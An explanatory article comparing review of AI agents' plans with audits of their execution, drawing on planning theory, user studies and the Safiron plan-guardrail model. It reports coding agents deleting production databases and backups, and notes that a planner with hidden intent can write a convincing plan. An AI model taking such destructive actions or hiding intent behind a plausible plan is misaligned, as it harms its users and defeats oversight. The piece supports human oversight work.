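# Auditing an AI-written plan compared with auditing its execution

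## The case for reviewing plans, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It can search files, run programs, edit databases and send messages. Many agents can write a plan before they act, so the people responsible for an agent can check both the plan and the execution for errors or bad intent. Plan review means judging the plan before any of its steps runs. An execution audit means judging what the agent did, during or after the run, from the record of the run, the finished product or the state the agent left behind. Many engineers and some AI safety researchers would put most of the effort into reviewing the plan, because they see plans as short and readable and executions as long and hard to follow.

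### One job, from plan to trajectory

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent replies with six steps:

1. List every table in the old database and every application that reads from it.
2. Make a backup, and restore it once as a test.
3. Create the new database with the same structure.
4. Copy the records across in batches.
5. Compare the two databases and correct any differences.
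6. Point the applications at the new database and shut down the old one.

This is a plan, a description, written before the agent acts, of the steps it intends to take towards a goal. The agent carries out the plan by making tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model, in a fixed format, for the surrounding software to run a particular function with particular arguments, such as a given query on a given database. The software runs the function and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. Suppose the whole job takes 400 calls. Copying the records alone might take 150 of them, because some batches time out, some phone numbers arrive in the wrong format, and the agent has to rewrite its copying script twice.

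The execution consists of the agent's actions, with their arguments, results and effects on the world. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations (whatever the tools returned). This record may not match the actual effects. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight. The announcement is part of the trajectory, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the migration, the outcome is whether the customers' records are in the new database, complete and readable, regardless of what the agent claims in its closing message.

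The model that writes the plan is the planner, and the model or program that carries it out is the executor. One model can do both jobs, but *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that designers often split them to save money. An expensive model writes the plan once, and a smaller model, or ordinary code that matches each step to a function, does most of the work. A worker model is an executor that receives one short subtask at a time from a planner. It might receive an instruction to copy rows 40,000 to 50,000 of the orders table, with no information about the rest of the migration.

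Del Rosario and colleagues describe an optional "verifier" (which can be a person, a set of fixed rules or another model) that inspects the plan before the executor starts. They advise giving an automated verifier a different prompt or a different model from the planner's so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. When the concern is bad intent as well as error, the reviewer is often a "trusted model", meaning one that its users judge unlikely to work against them, often because it is weaker or better tested than the model whose work it reviews.

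### Planning first, or choosing one action at a time

An agent can also work without a plan of this kind. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop that became a standard design for agents. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats. In the paper's notation, the agent at step *t* has a context *c<sub>t</sub>* of every observation and action so far, and chooses its next action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a thought, which changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation, but is added to the context and so can influence every later choice.

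Thoughts in a ReAct trajectory can include plans. But the agent writes them while it is working and revises them as results come in, so a reviewer can never see the whole plan before any of it has been carried out. A migration agent of this kind would inspect the old database, copy a table, look at the result and decide what to do next. It might not mention shutting down the old database until the thought just before it did so. Oversight therefore has to happen during the run. Yao and colleagues proposed letting a person correct the agent's course by editing its thoughts.

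In the alternative design, plan-then-execute, the planner writes the full plan before the executor carries it out. Del Rosario and colleagues credit this design with lower cost on long tasks and more predictable behaviour, and they call the plan a "clear, auditable artifact of the agent's intent". A ReAct agent looks only one step ahead and can get stuck repeating a failed action. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of its failures on a question-answering test with a 2022 model, and 47% were reasoning errors, a class that included such loops. Planning first is more rigid. If the second of six steps fails, the remaining four may make no sense, so the agent needs a way to replan, that is, to change the remaining steps in response to what execution has revealed.

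Developers have largely settled on combining advance planning with decisions made during execution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the ReAct loop for exploratory work in unfamiliar surroundings and plan-then-execute for well-defined tasks with known tools. It also describes a common hybrid in which the agent follows an overall plan but runs a ReAct loop within each step. The migration agent works this way. Its plan has six steps, and it chooses nearly all of its 400 tool calls during execution. A reviewer who approves the plan therefore approves the six steps without seeing any of the calls.

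### Why the plan looks like the better place to look

The simplest argument for reviewing plans is that they take much less time to read than trajectories. If a trajectory has 400 tool calls, and each call and its result fill 250 words, it runs to 100,000 words and takes more than eight hours to read at 200 words a minute. The plan takes about half a minute. A company that runs fifty such jobs a week can have someone read every plan but hardly any of the trajectories.

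Plans are also written in ordinary language. The manager responsible for customer data may be unable to read a database query, but can still object that the sixth step shuts down the old system on the same day the new one goes live. And a plan puts the whole strategy in one place, which helps most with spotting omissions. If the agent never meant to make a backup, a reviewer can see that fairly easily in a six-line plan, but in the trajectory would have to notice that one call is missing among 400.

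Agents can also do damage faster than anyone can read. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. An audit of that trajectory could explain the loss, but it would come too late to prevent it.

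A case from earlier in 2026 is even closer to the running example. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code during a server migration when the agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records that the commands removed both the live system and its backups. Amazon's support staff helped recover the data within about a day. Grigorev responded by moving the review earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*, he now reads every plan the agent presents and runs any destructive action himself.

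These cases show that review after the event can come too late, but they are weaker evidence that reading a plan would have been enough. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent at DataTalks.Club went wrong while trying to delete duplicates it had created by mistake. "Remove the duplicates" would have looked sensible in any plan. Grigorev also added deletion protection and regular test restores, which work whether or not anyone has read the plan carefully.

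### Who makes the argument

GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, tells customers in its 2026 playbook that the most valuable human checkpoint is usually on the plan, before the agent builds anything. It reasons that by the time an agent has written code, it has already fixed the approach, scope and assumptions, so reviewing the code can catch implementation mistakes but rarely overturns a bad plan. GitLab therefore recommends that a person settle the approach, success criteria and edge cases first. The later review can then be a lighter check that the agent did what it had permission to do. GitLab would keep even the early checkpoint light for small, reversible changes. This is a vendor's advice, not a research finding, though it matches many developers' wish to spend their attention where it is most useful.

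Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023), a proposal from AI safety, describes a more ambitious version. Its "open agency" divides the work among separate roles, and was meant to replace the picture behind much earlier thinking about dangerous AI, in which one powerful agent forms its plans internally, perhaps secretly, and then acts on them. In an open agency, generative models propose several competing plans on request, other models and people criticise and compare them, and people choose. Various agents then carry out the chosen plan in small increments, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. For the migration, three models might each draft a plan, two more might look for faults in the drafts, and the company's engineer would pick a plan and pass it to worker models.

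The safety benefit comes from passing the plan from one component to another, because the plan then has to exist as a document the next component can act on. A plan that stays inside one agent can take any form. Drexler infers that a person may be able to read the document too, "with caveats", and that reviewers can reject a badly explained plan. He adds that the roles are separate even if the systems are not, so one very capable model could fill all of them. A later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, assigns the choice among plans to humans, with AI systems advising them. It rests the case for trust on the whole arrangement of rivals, critics and monitors, so no single component has to be reliable, and Drexler never proposed reviewing a plan without also monitoring its execution.

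Readers of Drexler's post raised two objections that apply to plan review in general. The first was that writing a plan down does not show that it is honest. A planner with something to hide can produce a clear, well-argued document, so the commenter wanted evidence from the model's internal activations at the time it wrote the plan. The second was that a reviewer contributes little by choosing among plans. Even picking the best of four billion proposals would convey only 32 bits of information about what people want, since 2<sup>32</sup> is roughly four billion, while a serious proposal contains kilobytes. By the same reckoning, a yes or no on a single plan conveys at most one bit, so the planner settles nearly everything in it.

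The point about information is correct, but it limits only how far a reviewer can shape a plan by selection alone, which is why the commenter suggested repeated rounds of feedback. The reviewer's ability to spot a bad plan is unaffected, because stopping a plan takes only one bit. The objection about honesty is more serious because it applies however carefully the reviewer reads.

### What "easier" means

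People who say that plans are easier to check than executions may be making any of three claims:

1. A plan costs less to read.
2. A reader judges a plan more accurately.
3. A good verdict on the plan is enough to trust what follows.

Nobody seriously disputes the claim about cost, but it is the least useful of the three on its own because it can be true even if the other two are false.

A plan is short because it leaves things out, and the fault may lie in what it leaves out, so a short plan is not necessarily easier to judge accurately. For example, "Copy the records across in batches" reads the same whether the copying script will preserve every name or cut off the long ones. The trajectory is tedious to read, but it contains evidence that the plan cannot, such as error messages, row counts and test results. A reader who spends eight hours on a trajectory might judge it better than a reader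 who spends half a minute on a plan, or might not, if their attention fails around the two-hundredth call. Only measurement can show which review is more accurate.

A reader can judge a plan perfectly and still learn little about its execution. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, instructs its plan judge to rate the first plan only on its intrinsic quality, given the context and tools available when the agent wrote it, and never to infer flaws in it from what the agent did later. That is a fair way to grade a plan, but a high grade does not show whether the agent kept to the plan or carried it out competently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permission to act and reliability in acting need separate assessment, because an agent's workflow may let it carry on while its errors pile up. Some of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight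 of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) nevertheless treat an agent's plan as a faithful stand-in for its work.

Testing the claim about accuracy requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer who flags everything detects every fault but is useless. Both rates apply equally to plans and trajectories.

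Suppose that 20 of 200 migration plans contain a serious fault. A reviewer objects to 16 of the 20 faulty plans, a detection rate of 80%, and to 18 of the 180 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Fewer than half of the 34 objections are justified, because sound plans so outnumber faulty ones. Of the 166 plans the reviewer approves, only four are faulty. But if one sound plan in twenty goes wrong in execution, through a bad script or a careless deletion, about eight of the 162 approved sound plans will fail. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 faulty plans would not prevent those eight failures.

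## What checking a plan involves, and why it is a prediction

A computer program can review one kind of plan perfectly, without any judgement. These plans come from classical planning, a branch of AI that grew out of STRIPS, a planning system published in 1971. They are far more exact than anything a migration agent would write, so they make it easier to see what the reviewer of an ordinary plan lacks.

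### A check that needs no judgement

A classical planner works with a fixed set of facts, each of which is either true or false. The facts that are true at a given moment make up the state. Every action has three lists: its preconditions (facts that must be true before anyone can perform it), the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The checker starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. It confirms that the current state contains every precondition of the next action, and then works out the state that follows:

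new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

If every action is possible when its turn comes, and the last state contains the goal, the plan is valid.

A simplified version of the customer-database move has four actions and six facts. OLD means the old database exists, and COPY means the new one holds a copy of it. CHECKED means the agent has compared the two. ON-OLD means the applications use the old database, and ON-NEW means they use the new one. FREED means the old storage is available again. At the start, only OLD and ON-OLD are true. The goal is for ON-NEW and FREED to be true.

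| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | OLD | nothing | COPY | OLD, ON-OLD, COPY |
| Verify copy | OLD, COPY | nothing | CHECKED | OLD, ON-OLD, COPY, CHECKED |
| Switch over | CHECKED, ON-OLD | ON-OLD | ON-NEW | OLD, COPY, CHECKED, ON-NEW |
| Delete original | OLD, CHECKED, ON-NEW | OLD | FREED | COPY, CHECKED, ON-NEW, FREED |

The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan passes. If the plan omits the step that verifies the copy, the state after copying is OLD, ON-OLD and COPY. Switching over needs CHECKED, which is missing, so the checker rejects the plan at its second action. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses a slightly different definition, in which an impossible action can go ahead but has no effect. The plan still fails under that definition, because neither the switch nor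 the deletion would do anything and the goal would not be reached.

The checker has no information about databases. It found the missing step only because whoever described the actions had listed CHECKED as a precondition for switching and for deleting. Without those two entries, the three-action plan would have passed. The table's entry for "Verify copy" is more optimistic, because it adds CHECKED every time, as though the comparison could never find a difference.

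### Where the check stops being cheap

For a given set of action descriptions, the check takes time proportional to the length of the plan, because the program handles each action once. Finding a plan is much harder. With *n* facts there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so six facts allow 64 states and 300 facts allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves these problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

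Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It concerns the worst case, and some kinds of planning are easy. To rearrange stacks of blocks, for example, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up.

Checking also has worst cases, and one is a very long plan. In a problem with *n* true-or-false facts, the shortest plan has fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> actions, because a longer plan would pass through some state twice and the planner could cut out the loop. But the shortest plan can come close to that limit. Suppose a counter has 20 binary digits, all at zero, each action adds one, and the goal is to turn every digit to one. This problem has only 20 facts, but its shortest plan has 1,048,575 actions, and the checker has to handle each of them once.

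Hierarchical plans are harder to check for a different reason. They contain abstract steps that an agent can carry out in more than one way. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of leaving a building by the stairs or by the elevator. Verifying such a plan means deciding whether a given sequence of basic actions is a valid way to carry out the abstract steps. For the migration, that means deciding whether the 400 tool calls are a valid way to carry out the six steps. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They call the classical check trivial by comparison.

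Behnke and colleagues proved the result by rewriting a puzzle known to be hard as a plan. In the puzzle, guards stand at road junctions, and each guard watches every road that meets there. The task is to determine whether a given number of guards, say three, can watch every road in the network. In the plan, each road becomes an abstract step that the agent can carry out at either end of the road. The sequence of actions fits the plan only if three junctions are enough. None of these actions has any preconditions or effects, so the only difficulty is working out which action belongs to which step. A migration log presents a similar problem because a query that counts rows might belong to the initial survey, the copying or the final comparison. The difficulty largely disappears if every step, and every way of carrying it out, has a fixed order, because Behnke and colleagues show that the check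 then takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

Plans can also branch. A plan with ten decision points, each with three possible outcomes, has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 paths through it. A program can sometimes check many paths together, but not always. Behnke and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Lang and Zanuttini that checking a plan with branches and loops can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the plan. This makes checking such a plan provably harder than finding a classical plan.

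### Predicting a state and observing one

All these results concern how hard it is to check a plan, alone or compared with finding one, but someone deciding where to put review effort needs to compare checking a plan with checking what the agent did. Even if checking a plan is far easier than finding one, it may be harder or less accurate than checking the execution.

A finished product can be easy to check when its plan is not, though people often treat examples of easily checked products as evidence about plans. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. The layperson does this by clicking on things and seeing what happens, and could not tell from the engineers' plans whether the site was going to work. Wei also gives an opposite example, a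 diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test for benefits. The plan is one line long, and nearly all the time needed to check it is spent waiting for the diet's effects.

In the database example, the plan reviewer and the auditor both want to know the state after each action. The reviewer calculates it from the action's lists, whereas the auditor reads it from the log or queries the database. Their results agree if the lists are accurate, but only the auditor can discover an error in the lists. At "Verify copy", for example, the reviewer has to assume that the comparison will succeed, while the auditor might see that the new database has 13 fewer rows than the 1,204,311 in the old one.

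Errors in prediction accumulate. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of correctly predicting the effect of each of six steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%. A wrong prediction at the second step can make every later one wrong, because each prediction starts from the state predicted for the previous step. Someone auditing the execution can also misread a log, but they can still check the actual state after the third step even if they misread the second.

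Auditing the execution sometimes also takes less work than checking the plan. An auditor can find out whether the 20-digit counter reached its goal by reading the 20 digits, without examining the million actions that set them. But an auditor who looks only at the final state can miss some of what the agent did. The new database could be perfect even if the agent had left an unprotected copy of the records on a public server.

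When a plan branches, an auditor of its execution has to follow only the path the agent took, out of 59,049 possible paths. But if the company uses the same plan for fifty migrations, auditing the first reveals little about the paths the others will take. Someone who reviews the plan itself and finds a fault can remove it from all fifty.

Some parts of plan review don't require prediction. A reviewer can object to a step that would send customer records to an outside address by reading the plan, because that step is unacceptable whatever happens next. Auditors of execution sometimes have to predict too, since they can't tell from a log written in June whether the new database will cope with the traffic in December.

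The difference between prediction and observation also bears on a long dispute among AI safety researchers over whether checking work is easier than producing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* in 2022 that people cannot inspect the output of a very capable system and tell whether its consequences will be good. He added that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's actions before it carries them out, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking is far easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. But researchers and engineers often check an idea by building it or running an experiment, so their experience is better evidence that results are easy to check than that plans are. John Wentworth, who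 disagrees with Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, accepts that some properties of plans are easy to check but argues that some important ones are not. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* largely takes Christiano's side. Its author judged that, as of about April 2026, models did almost nothing in security research that a person could not understand if the model narrated the work as it went along. A commenter replied by quoting Yudkowsky's condition, "before it executes". Both could be right, because the author's evidence is about observing work as it happens, while Yudkowsky's claim is about predicting its effects beforehand.

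### What a plan in ordinary language lacks

The classical check works because everyone has agreed in advance what each action does. But a step in an agent's plan, such as "Copy the records across in batches", doesn't list its preconditions, additions or deletions, so each reader supplies their own. One reviewer may assume that the agent will pause new orders during the copying, while another assumes that orders will continue and the agent will copy the new ones later. Both may approve the step while expecting the agent to do different things.

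Even a careful reader will leave some effects off the lists. In Bylander's model, actions have no indirect side effects, and anything an action doesn't mention stays the same. Actions in real systems can have side effects. The single call that deleted the PocketOS database also deleted the backups. A reviewer who thought it removed only the database would have left the backups off the delete list and reached the wrong conclusion, even with sound reasoning.

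Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes unless the plan changes it. In a working company, customers keep placing orders between "Verify copy" and "Switch over", so the comparison may be out of date by the time the applications move, although no action in the plan has deleted CHECKED. The four-action plan could therefore lose an afternoon's orders even though it passed a perfect check.

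The other difficulty is that one step in ordinary language covers many actions. In the formal system that Behnke and colleagues use, only basic actions have preconditions and effects, and an abstract step is just a name. In *More than a Name?*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues examine systems in which a designer can also give abstract steps preconditions and effects. The designer can then test whether each detailed way of carrying out a step matches what the step is supposed to mean.

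A company could do something similar for the migration. It might specify that the copying step starts only after a successful test restore and ends when every row in the new database is identical to its original. The reviewer would then have a specific definition to approve, and the auditor could test the result against it. But someone has to write the definition, and the agent's script may still fail to meet it. Wei points out that work done beforehand can make checking much less work in general. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but anyone with a good set of tests can check a solution quickly. For a database copy, however, those tests need a copy to run on.

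### Short because it leaves choices open

If the planner had to settle in advance everything the six-step plan leaves for later, it would have to write out all 400 calls with their arguments. At 100 words a call, the plan would run to 40,000 words and still be incomplete, because the planner does not know which batches will time out or which phone numbers will be in the wrong format. It would also need instructions for every result that might occur, whereas the execution contains only the results that did. A complete plan could therefore be longer than the trajectory it was supposed to save people from reading.

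Most plans are between six lines and 40,000 words long, and the amount of detail determines which faults a reviewer can find. A reviewer given only the step "Copy the records across in batches" can see that copying comes after the backup, but not much else. A fuller version might specify batches of 10,000 rows and have the agent retry any batch that fails. The reviewer can then object that retrying a batch that failed halfway through will create duplicates. The reviewer would have to read the commands, which are code, to see that the new database allows 50 characters for a name where the old one allowed 100. No plan, however detailed, would show whether any customer has a name longer than 50 characters, because that depends on the data.

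A planner can shorten a plan without leaving choices open. A 20-line script with a loop can specify all 150 copying calls. The million-action plan for the counter also becomes very short, because the planner can define a routine for the first digit, use it in a routine for the first two, and so on up to 20. Planning researchers call such routines macros. But Bäckström and Jonsson proved in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) that plans do not always have useful short forms of this kind, although they do in some restricted cases.

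A short, complete script may still be hard to review, because the reviewer has to work out what it will do when it runs. In the extreme case this is impossible, since no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Few migration scripts are that hard to analyze, but 20 lines of code can take longer to understand than 20 lines of instructions.

Leaving choices open is also useful because the agent learns things during the work that nobody knew when it wrote the plan. If the plan fixed every call, the first badly formatted phone number would stop the job, and the agent would have to replan and ask for approval again. With the six-step plan, it can choose a format, convert the numbers and carry on, but nobody will have approved the format it chose.

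## How well people and models judge plans before anything runs

Reviewing a plan largely means predicting what will happen when an agent carries it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested how well members of the public make that prediction. They recruited people through Prolific, a paid-study website, and analysed the answers of 248 who passed attention checks. Each participant worked with the same agent on six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

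### Most people trusted every plan

For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, so the agent would carry out one and skip the other. The step makes sense in English, but a participant who remembered the one-action rule, which He and colleagues had explained in a tutorial, could have found the fault by reading the plan.

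The study used a two-by-two design with 60 to 64 participants in each group. One group could only edit the plan, one could only step in during execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Participants who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who could step in saw each action before the agent took it and could approve, comment on or replace it.

Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5 and counted an answer as "calibrated trust" if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted a plan graded lower. Depending on the task and the group, between 75% and 97% of participants showed calibrated trust on the three sound plans, compared with between 3% and 27% on the three flawed plans.

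Most people trusted every plan, which explains both ranges even though they look like opposite results. This is easiest to see in the two groups that could not edit, since everyone in them judged identical plans. Averaged over the tasks, these participants distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so they did no better than someone who objected to plans at random.

The group that could neither edit nor step in shows how little trust had to do with results:

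| Task | Grade of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The table also shows a weakness in calibrated trust as a measure. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent usually got the right result anyway, so the people who trusted the plan were mostly right about the outcome. The Japan plan had no flaw, so the 81% who trusted it count as calibrated, but the agent nearly always chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. The currency task is the clearest failure of plan review. The plan was bad and the agent failed every time, but nine in ten people expected it to succeed.

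Participants' ratings of their own expertise with language models had almost no correlation with calibrated trust in plans (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). He and colleagues think the plans misled people by being plausible, since all six had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

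Three flawed plans cover only a few of the ways a plan can go wrong. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. An engineer whose own customers' records are at risk might read more carefully, and would know more about databases than most people know about how an agent handles a currency exchange.

### What editing changed

Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and on average they made the plans slightly worse. The mean grade was 3.8 in the groups that could not edit, and 3.6 and 3.7 in the groups that could. Part of this drop was to be expected, since three of the plans started with the top grade and could not improve. But the television repair plan could have improved, and its average grade also fell, from 3.0 to 2.7 in one group and 2.9 in the other. In the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect,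 95% and 89% of results were correct without editing, compared with 75% and 82% with it.

The currency plan was the exception. Some participants split the overloaded step in two, which gave the agent both actions it needed. The average grade rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4, and the success rate rose from 0% to 10% and 13%. The editing tools could repair the plan, but most participants had not noticed that it needed repair.

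Stepping in during execution helped most with the trip to Japan. About 22% of the runs ended correctly when participants could correct the agent as it worked, compared with about 5% when they could not. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution helped more consistently than involvement in planning. But the group that could be involved in both got 56% of its tasks right, against 54% for the group that could be involved in neither, and the difference is not statistically significant. The extra involvement also took more mental effort.

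He and colleagues also examined 717 cases in which the agent's plan had the top grade, and the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In 49% of these failures, the agent used the right actions with at least one wrong argument. In another 49% it could not produce a valid action at some step, and in the remaining 3% it chose the wrong action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so these error rates don't show how often agents fail in 2026. The causes are still relevant because an agent usually chooses its arguments after the reviewer has approved the plan. For example, a migration agent with a perfect plan could still copy the right records into the wrong table.

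The finding about trust depends less on the model's age. A stronger planner will write fewer flawed plans, but its flawed plans may be at least as plausible as a weaker planner's.

Results were much worse when the plan was bad. The agent succeeded in about 2% of cases where the plan was graded 1 or 2, 59% where it was graded 3 or 4, and 67% where it was graded 5. These figures mix different tasks, so plan quality does not account for the whole difference. But they suggest that a reviewer would gain much more from catching the worst plans than from improving mediocre ones.

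### Experts before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts judge plans, using research proposals for new ways of prompting language models. In an earlier study, researchers wrote some of the proposals and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Other researchers scored them all without knowing which were which, and preferred those written by the AI.

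Si and colleagues then had people carry out the proposals. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a proposal at random from the topics that researcher had chosen. Of these proposals, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself, and each wrote a short paper on the results. A panel of 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and the code. The average scores, out of 10, were:

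| Measure | AI proposals, before | AI proposals, after | Human proposals, before | Human proposals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI's proposals fell by one to two points on every measure. Scores for the human proposals barely changed, except for the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The AI's proposals fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ones, a statistically significant difference on all four measures. The second panel may have been stricter than the first, but it would then have marked down both sets.

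Anyone choosing between the two sets of proposals on paper would have picked the AI's. After execution, the human proposals scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects the differences could be due to chance. This is a problem for schemes such as Drexler's open agency, in which people choose among competing plans, because here the choice would have brought no benefit and might have made the results worse.

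The effectiveness score meant different things in the two rounds. First-round reviewers had to predict whether a method would work, while second-round reviewers could look at the experimental results. Many first-round reviewers handled the uncertainty by assuming the method would work. One said that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments worked, but admitted that the method might be useless.

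Other mistakes had less to do with prediction. The second panel complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements. A careful reader could have found some of these faults in the proposals, but the first reviewers rarely mentioned them. Seeing a finished experiment apparently prompted people to raise them.

Reviewers also gave some proposals credit for work that was unlikely to happen. Six of the AI's proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the outputs. The researchers who carried out these proposals used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one case, the first reviewers had praised the planned human study as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without these six projects, and the AI proposals'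 scores still fell significantly more than those of the human proposals.

On most measures, a proposal's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards. For the AI's proposals, the relationship between excitement scores before and after execution was moderately negative, so the proposals that readers found most exciting tended to excite reviewers less after the results were available.

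Research is unusually uncertain work, and these proposals came from one narrow field and one 2024 model. An experienced engineer should be better at predicting how a database migration will go than a researcher is at predicting whether a new idea will work. But the study shows that even experts can misjudge plans, and that reviewers can overrate AI-written plans more than human ones.

### How developers rely on plans

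The studies by He and Si measured what people think of plans, while Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 software developers how they use plans. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each, and the results were published in June 2026. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning together with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result.

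Developers commonly drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote the hardest part of the code themselves and gave it to the agent as a starting point. This is a more active job than approving a finished plan, because the developer adds information that the agent lacks. Developers found it hard to know how much to add. One gave the example of asking the agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would write code for exactly that route, but the developer would have wanted a setting for the length of the stop.

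Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked at its logs only skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five developers who also relied on the plan after the work was done, trusting it to reflect what the agent did and checking it instead of the code. One of them looked only at the plan and the end result, and did not care what the agent did in between. This habit makes a mistake in plan review more serious, because a developer who has approved a bad plan is unlikely to find the fault by looking at the same plan again. Checking the plan instead of the code is also reliable only if agents keep to their plans, which other researchers have measured.

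Not everyone worked this way. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would ask how it worked. Others relied on tests, which at least provide evidence from running the code. Developers trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One had to trust it on how to use an unfamiliar software library, and another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

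The developers also differed in how much they let an agent do without asking. Some spent a long time on settings and kept lists of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings, so the manufacturer had in effect decided which actions needed a person's approval.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and nearly all were heavy users at companies with generous budgets. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who hand over longer jobs may watch more closely. Because the interviews record only what the developers said they do, they can't show how many bad plans the developers approved or whether planning saved more time than it took.

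### A model as the reviewer

A model can read every plan without getting tired. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, trained a model called Safiron to do this. A separate program first converts the list of tool calls an agent intends to make into a standard format. These plans are much more detailed than the six steps of the database migration, because each entry is a single action. Safiron then reads the plan, classifies it as harmless or risky, identifies the type of risk, and gives a short explanation.

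Real examples of harmful plans are scarce, so Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 training examples with a language model. The model first wrote a harmless plan for an invented situation. To produce a risky version, it then did one of four things:

- changed a single action into a harmful one
- replaced several consecutive actions
- cut the plan short and gave it a new, harmful ending
- inserted a harmful detour that still led to the original last action

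Safiron started as a small open model. It learned from these examples in two stages, first by imitating the correct answers and then by trial and error. In the second stage it earned a full point for getting both the verdict and the type of risk right, and half a point for recognising a risky plan but naming the wrong type.

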